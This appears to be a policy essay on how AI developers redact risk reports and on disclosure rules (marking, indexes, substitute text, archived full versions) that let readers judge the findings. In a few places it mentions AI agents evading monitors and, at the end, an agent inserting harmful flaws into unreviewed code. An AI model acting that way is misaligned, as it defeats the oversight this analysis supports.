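This argument supports the EU's arrangement better than the American ones. The AI Office gets the full model report, including any frank admissions. California and New York get summaries written by the company, which can leave those admissions out of the summaries too.

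### The developer as judge of its own removals

The main objection to the state laws is that the developer decides what is "necessary" to redact. Neither state gives an official the job of reviewing and rejecting redactions. A developer's staff may sincerely believe that a failed safeguard should be kept secret for security, but they also have other reasons to keep it quiet. Europe's drug regulator can reject a company's redactions, and in its first year of reviewing them, it found that most of those made for commercial reasons were unjustified.

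An Attorney General could sue over an unjustified redaction, arguing that the published document didn't comply with the law. But the Attorney General would first have to suspect a problem in text that nobody outside the company had read. The $1 million penalty is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

Such a suspicion is most likely to come from employees. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

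California's act lists the people an employee can safely tell about a concern, and outside evaluators such as METR aren't among them. Its protections therefore wouldn't necessarily cover an engineer who told an evaluator that a redaction hid a failed safeguard. The engineer would be safer telling the Attorney General, who may never have seen the report, than telling the evaluator reviewing it.

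## Disclosure rules for findings that rest on withheld evidence

California and New York make developers explain their redactions, but neither state requires them to disclose whether the redacted text affected their conclusions. An assessor can write better rules into an access agreement before anyone knows the results, or a company can adopt them as policy, without waiting for a legislature to make them compulsory. American courts, drug regulators and AI evaluators already use versions of most of these rules.

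### Marking and listing the gaps

The simplest rule is to mark every deletion where it occurs, so that readers of a risk report can see which claims have had supporting evidence removed. American freedom-of-information law already requires an agency that releases part of a record to show how much it deleted and which legal exemption it relied on, at the place of the deletion if that is technically feasible.

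Marking a redaction takes little effort, but the length of a black bar can reveal the word it covers. In 2004 the researchers David Naccache and Claire Whelan measured a blacked-out word in a declassified White House briefing about Osama bin Laden, then searched a dictionary for words that would fill the same width in the same typeface. Few of the matches made sense in the sentence, and the most likely was "Egyptian". A marker of fixed length avoids this problem.

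A company can get around the rule by having a sentence reworded instead of cut, which leaves no gap to mark. The rule therefore has to cover every change the company asks for, except corrections of factual errors. It can't cover evidence that the company never showed the assessor.

Readers also need to know what kind of information is missing and why. In the early 1970s Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the US Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, and a trial judge accepted its general sworn statement that the law exempted the documents. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that the statement was not enough. Only the government knew what the documents contained, so Vaughn could not effectively contest the exemption claims, and judges would have had to search the documents without help. The court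 required the government to itemise what it was withholding and match each part to an exemption and a reason, in a list that lawyers call a *Vaughn index*.

An index for a risk report should also name the claim that each removed passage bears on. A reader of a risk report wants to know how far to trust a finding, unlike someone using freedom-of-information law, who usually wants the document itself. An entry might read, "We removed an estimate of training compute because it would help competitors. The estimate supports the claim that this model is not much more capable than the last one."

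An index makes it harder to defend many different removals with one broad reason, as White did when replying to the British committee. With an index, the committee could have judged whether that reason was as convincing for a staffing figure as for a training method.

Writing an index takes time, though not much for a report with five or even fifty removals. The bigger weakness is boilerplate, since government agencies often repeat phrases from entry to entry, as Anthropic did in its footnotes in March 2026. A judge can reject a vague Vaughn index or read the documents in private, and the European drug regulator can reject a row in a company's justification table. An AI assessor usually has no such power, but it can write the descriptions itself and ask the company only for the reasons.

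The index should also give the total number of removals. A statement that covers only the important ones, like METR's in its November review of Anthropic's section on automated research, leaves readers unsure whether there were others.

### Saying what the missing text showed

For each removal, the assessor should state whether it was material and whether it made the assessor more or less worried. Otherwise readers have to guess, and the evidence missing from Anthropic's reports has been worrying in some cases and reassuring in others. Stating the direction takes only a few words and will rarely reveal a secret.

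Minor removals can still add up, as they could in METR's four-company report, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's monitoring is seriously flawed, which is odds of 1 to 9. The company removes an example of an agent evading the monitor, and such an example is 1.3 times as likely to turn up if the monitoring is flawed. Reading it would raise the reader's estimate to only 12.6%, so an assessor could fairly call it immaterial. But eight independent examples would multiply the odds by $1.3^8$, or about 8.2, and raise the estimate to

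$$\frac{8.2}{8.2+9} = 48\%$$

The assessor therefore has to judge the removals together as well as one at a time.

The text that replaces withheld evidence can tell readers more than which way the evidence points. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets a test for how good such text must be in American criminal cases. Congress passed the act because some defendants threatened to reveal secrets at trial, which pressured the government to drop the charges. A judge first decides in a private hearing which secrets the defendant may use. The government can then offer to replace a secret with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts that the secret would tend to prove. The judge accepts the substitute only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

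If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses to release the secret, the judge can dismiss charges or rule against the government on the point in question. In 1989 a judge found the government's substitutes inadequate in the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, and dismissed the case when the Attorney General would not release the originals. Prosecutors had charged Fernandez with making false statements in the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels.

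Replacement text in a risk report is adequate if it leaves a careful reader with much the same view of the finding as the original would. The assessor should draft it, and the company should object only by identifying particular words and explaining what harm they would do. If the company drafts it, readers may get a vague claim such as "the monitor performed well in our tests".

The Fernandez prosecution was dismissed because the government insisted on secrecy, but an AI company that refuses to allow adequate replacement text usually faces no consequences. An assessor can change that by publishing two judgments, one based on all the evidence and one that gives the company no credit for favourable evidence that readers can't assess. Readers need both, because the second judgment ignores real evidence and may be less accurate. METR took a step in this direction in 2025 by trying to indicate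 wherever non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

Public wording should also be no more confident than the private version. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would have broken this rule, because a higher figure was described as plausible in the private text that Brinsa quotes. The Iraq white paper would have broken it too, because it dropped "we judge". To apply the rule, someone with both versions compares each conclusion and its stated probability, confidence level and exceptions. Publishing the uncertainty usually reveals no company secrets, though a gap in the company's knowledge can occasionally be sensitive.

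The rule's main drawback is that staff who expect this comparison may word the private version more firmly, or mention their doubts only in conversation. An assessor can partly prevent this by asking them for a best estimate and a range in writing, because a range is harder to keep vague than a phrase such as "not yet".

### Vetoes, withdrawals and disputes

A redaction statement should disclose whether the company could have blocked the report, as Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed in October. But readers see this statement only if the report is published. To let readers learn that a report was blocked, the assessor and the company have to announce the work before it starts, including its subject, its expected date and who can stop it.

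A notice of withdrawal would cast suspicion on a company that withdrew for a harmless reason, so the company should be able to publish its explanation beside the notice. A company could also avoid the rule by withdrawing before the announcement, or by taking part but narrowing the questions. The assessor should therefore disclose changes of scope too, as METR did when Anthropic dropped the check on how it divided its computing power.

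In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to terms that cover some of these problems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the arrangement with Apollo Research, an evaluator that will place six people inside the company for four months. The team will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

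Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. These terms give OpenAI a great deal of control over which evidence from employees reaches the public, but readers can still learn that some of it is missing.

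The two organisations could still disagree about why OpenAI removed material. A second reviewer cleared to read the private version could check whether milder wording would avoid the harm the company describes, which would settle the matter without guessing at motives.

Using a private reviewer adds delay and gives one more person access to the withheld evidence. A company could also insist on a friendly reviewer or take months to respond. To prevent this, the access agreement can name several acceptable reviewers in advance and set a deadline, after which the assessor's replacement text goes into the report. A private reviewer's power would still come only from the contract, whereas a regulator could enforce its decision against a company that had never agreed to one.

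GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that evaluators working inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least every three months and have clear ways to escalate problems. Frequent reports would make a stalled dispute more visible, since readers would notice a missed report.

### Keeping the full version

The last rule is to give the full version to someone other than the developer and set a date for its release. An assessor who knows that the full version will be published has a strong reason to describe it fairly now. Most confidentiality duties in the contract excerpts OpenAI has published already lapse after two years. The release date can depend on the reason for secrecy. A description of a security hole can be published once the company has fixed it, but instructions for making a pathogen should probably never be released.

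Each extra copy of the withheld evidence also increases the risk of theft. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A regulator or a specialist archive with offline storage might protect several companies' secrets better than a small nonprofit, though no custodian is completely safe.

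A company that won't hand over a copy could instead publish a *cryptographic hash* of the full version, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the text from the hash. The company should add some random characters to the file first, so that outsiders can't confirm guesses about short passages. When the full version comes out, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company hasn't altered the file since publishing the hash. The company could still destroy the file, so a hash is a weaker safeguard than a copy held elsewhere.

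Companies could also keep asking for more time. Each extension should need a published reason and the second reviewer's agreement.

### Who needs to see the evidence

All these rules assume that some evidence will stay private. People who work on AI assessment disagree about how much the public loses when it does.

METR accepts redaction as a condition of access but insists on telling readers about it. Under the transparency approach it set out on 14 October 2026, METR has the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. These rights guarantee readers a warning but don't limit how much a company can remove, as METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed showed.

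METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) considers what outsiders need to know. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR suggested that developers share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, even if they never release those models. More sensitive information could go only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that such duties might leak competitive information or discourage developers from looking for risks. Every rule in this section could also discourage developers from looking, because a company that doesn't run a test has no results to disclose.

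Under Cotra's standard, *evidence transparency*, evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could interpret the evidence themselves. Her example is METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. METR withheld its prompts and code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

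She expects companies to benefit too. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who could be harmed by a loss of control over AI but have much less to gain than company staff from moving fast. It would help everyone tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones, since lenient evaluators would have to show their work.

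*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public transparency alone can't create well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors get deep access to a company and check its claims. The auditors could publish a summarised or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

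Each audit would carry one of four *AI Assurance Levels*, which show how much confidence its conclusions deserve:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI.
- Level 2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
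- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A published level would partly make up for a redacted description of an auditor's methods. Someone who reads "we found no serious flaws" would at least know roughly how thoroughly the auditor had looked and how much it had accepted without checking.

The two positions conflict over what readers need. On the auditing view, readers can rely on a conclusion if the auditor is competent, independent and thorough. Cotra doubts that anyone can yet identify such an auditor without seeing the auditor's evidence, because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Brundage and colleagues would address this with accreditation and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of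 American listed companies. But that body would also need agreed methods for judging auditors. Without them, two audits at the same level could rest on very different opinions about what a safe model looks like.

METR's November assessment illustrates the disagreement. Independent experts saw the evidence and published a conclusion with its main uncertainties, which comes close to meeting the auditing proposal's standard. It fell far short of Cotra's standard, because readers could not judge for themselves what had caused the acceleration. She is probably right for now about evidence of that kind, because experts who had seen it disagreed about what it meant. The auditing proposal is more convincing for details such as an unfixed security hole, because publishing them would do obvious harm and teach outside scientists little.

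These positions overlap. Cotra accepts that evaluators have to negotiate redactions to protect intellectual property, and three METR staff members are among the many contributors to the auditing paper, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all its claims. Both sides could support good replacement text and a second reviewer. Anthropic says its own arrangement aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Even if the arrangement fully achieved this, the public could still understand far less than either the evaluators or the company.

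### When describing a gap reveals the secret

METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide, which is a serious problem for any rule that requires precise descriptions. If an index entry read "results from a method that trains models without graded tasks", a competitor would learn that such a method exists and works well enough to be worth hiding, which may be the most valuable fact in the report.

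The assessor can usually describe how the withheld evidence affects the argument without revealing what it contains. For example, the report could cite "evidence about training methods, which made us more confident that AI caused the acceleration." Readers can then see which claim the evidence affects and in which direction, while competitors learn very little.

If even that reveals too much, and the second reviewer has confirmed that no fuller description would be safe, the assessor can combine several entries and give only their number and joint effect. Readers would then have to take those entries mostly on trust.

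Occasionally, disclosing that something has been withheld would itself reveal a secret. American freedom-of-information law lets an agency leave a deletion unmarked if the mark would cause the harm that the exemption is meant to prevent. Agencies can even refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which is called a *Glomar response* after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist sued over such a refusal in *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit told the agency to justify it publicly in as much detail as possible before the court considered secret explanations.

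When even the existence of withheld information is confidential, an assessor could include the same sentence in every report, warning that the report may omit such information. Because the sentence would appear in every report, it would reveal nothing about a particular company. However, readers could never be sure they knew about every gap, so the second reviewer should have to approve each undisclosed omission.

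While access is voluntary, strict rules may also lead companies to refuse it. If tougher terms had reduced METR's four-company pilot to two companies, the public would have lost any warning about the other two. An assessor might reasonably accept a late release date or an index with little detail to get evidence that nobody outside the company has seen.

Some rules should stay in place even then, because they reveal almost none of the company's secrets. The assessor should always be free to disclose a veto, to say whether the removed evidence made it more or less worried, and to keep its statements of doubt. A company that refuses these terms wants the benefit of an outside opinion without letting readers judge how far to trust it.

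Companies have already accepted several demanding terms. Anthropic let METR publish a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and OpenAI agreed that Apollo could explain the effect of redactions. But these companies volunteered, and others might not agree to the same terms. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, which would keep companies from shopping around for the most lenient auditor. A company could still refuse every auditor unless the law required an assessment, as it does for new drugs.

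### A redaction statement rewritten

Suppose an assessor studies an invented company whose AI agents write much of its software. It finds that an agent is unlikely to be able to slip a harmful flaw into the software unnoticed. The report opens with this redaction statement:

> At the company's request, we removed some confidential information from this report. The removals did not affect our conclusions.

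Both sentences are true, but readers can't tell how much evidence was withheld, which claims it concerned, or whether it would have worried them. The left column below contains a new statement that follows the rules.

| New redaction statement | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| "The company could remove its own confidential information, but it could not block this report or change our conclusions." | The finding is the assessor's own, and the report would have come out even if the finding had been bad. |
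| "The company asked for three removals and no rewording. We have marked each removal where it occurs." | The rest of the text is complete, apart from anything the company never showed the assessor. |
| "Removal 1 describes the 3 harmful flaws that human reviewers missed, out of 60 that we planted. Publishing the details would help attackers. These misses made us slightly more worried." | Human review misses about 5% of flaws like these. |
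| "Removal 2 is the share of code changes that no human reviewed, which was below 5%. The company says the exact figure would help competitors. It made us less worried, but we could not check it." | The finding depends partly on a company figure that may be wrong. |
| "Removal 3 is an employee's account of a period of less than two weeks when human review stopped. We removed the details to protect the employee. The account made us more worried." | The main safeguard has failed at least once. |
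| "Together, the removals made us more worried. We still think an agent is unlikely to succeed, and we have moderate confidence in that judgment. The private version gives the same judgment in the same words." | The public evidence looks somewhat better than the full evidence, but the public wording is no firmer. |
| "A second reviewer, whom the company did not choose, found these descriptions fair but thought the company could safely publish the exact figure in removal 2." | Someone else has checked the summaries, and the commercial reason for one removal is in dispute. |
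| "An independent archive holds the full version and will release it on 1 March 2029, except for details of any flaws that still work." | Readers will be able to check most of this later, so the assessor has a reason to be accurate now. |
| "Our finding no longer applies if the share of unreviewed changes reaches 5%." | Readers know which change at the company would make the finding out of date. |

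The condition in the last row follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse when an important one stops being true.

Readers can now do a rough calculation of their own. If a harmful flaw is equally likely to be in any code change, it gets through whenever no human looks at that change, and 5% of the time when someone does. The chance is therefore at most

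$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.8\%$$

Suppose the exact figure in the private version is 3.4%. Someone who knew it would calculate the chance as 8.2%, so the replacement text lets the public make nearly as good an estimate. If the company later stopped reviewing 40% of its changes, the chance would rise to 43%, and readers could see that the old finding no longer held.

They could also question the assessor's reasoning. An agent that knew which changes no human would review could put its flaw in one of those every time, and the 5% limit would then offer very little protection. A careful reader of the new statement would ask whether the assessor had tested for that.
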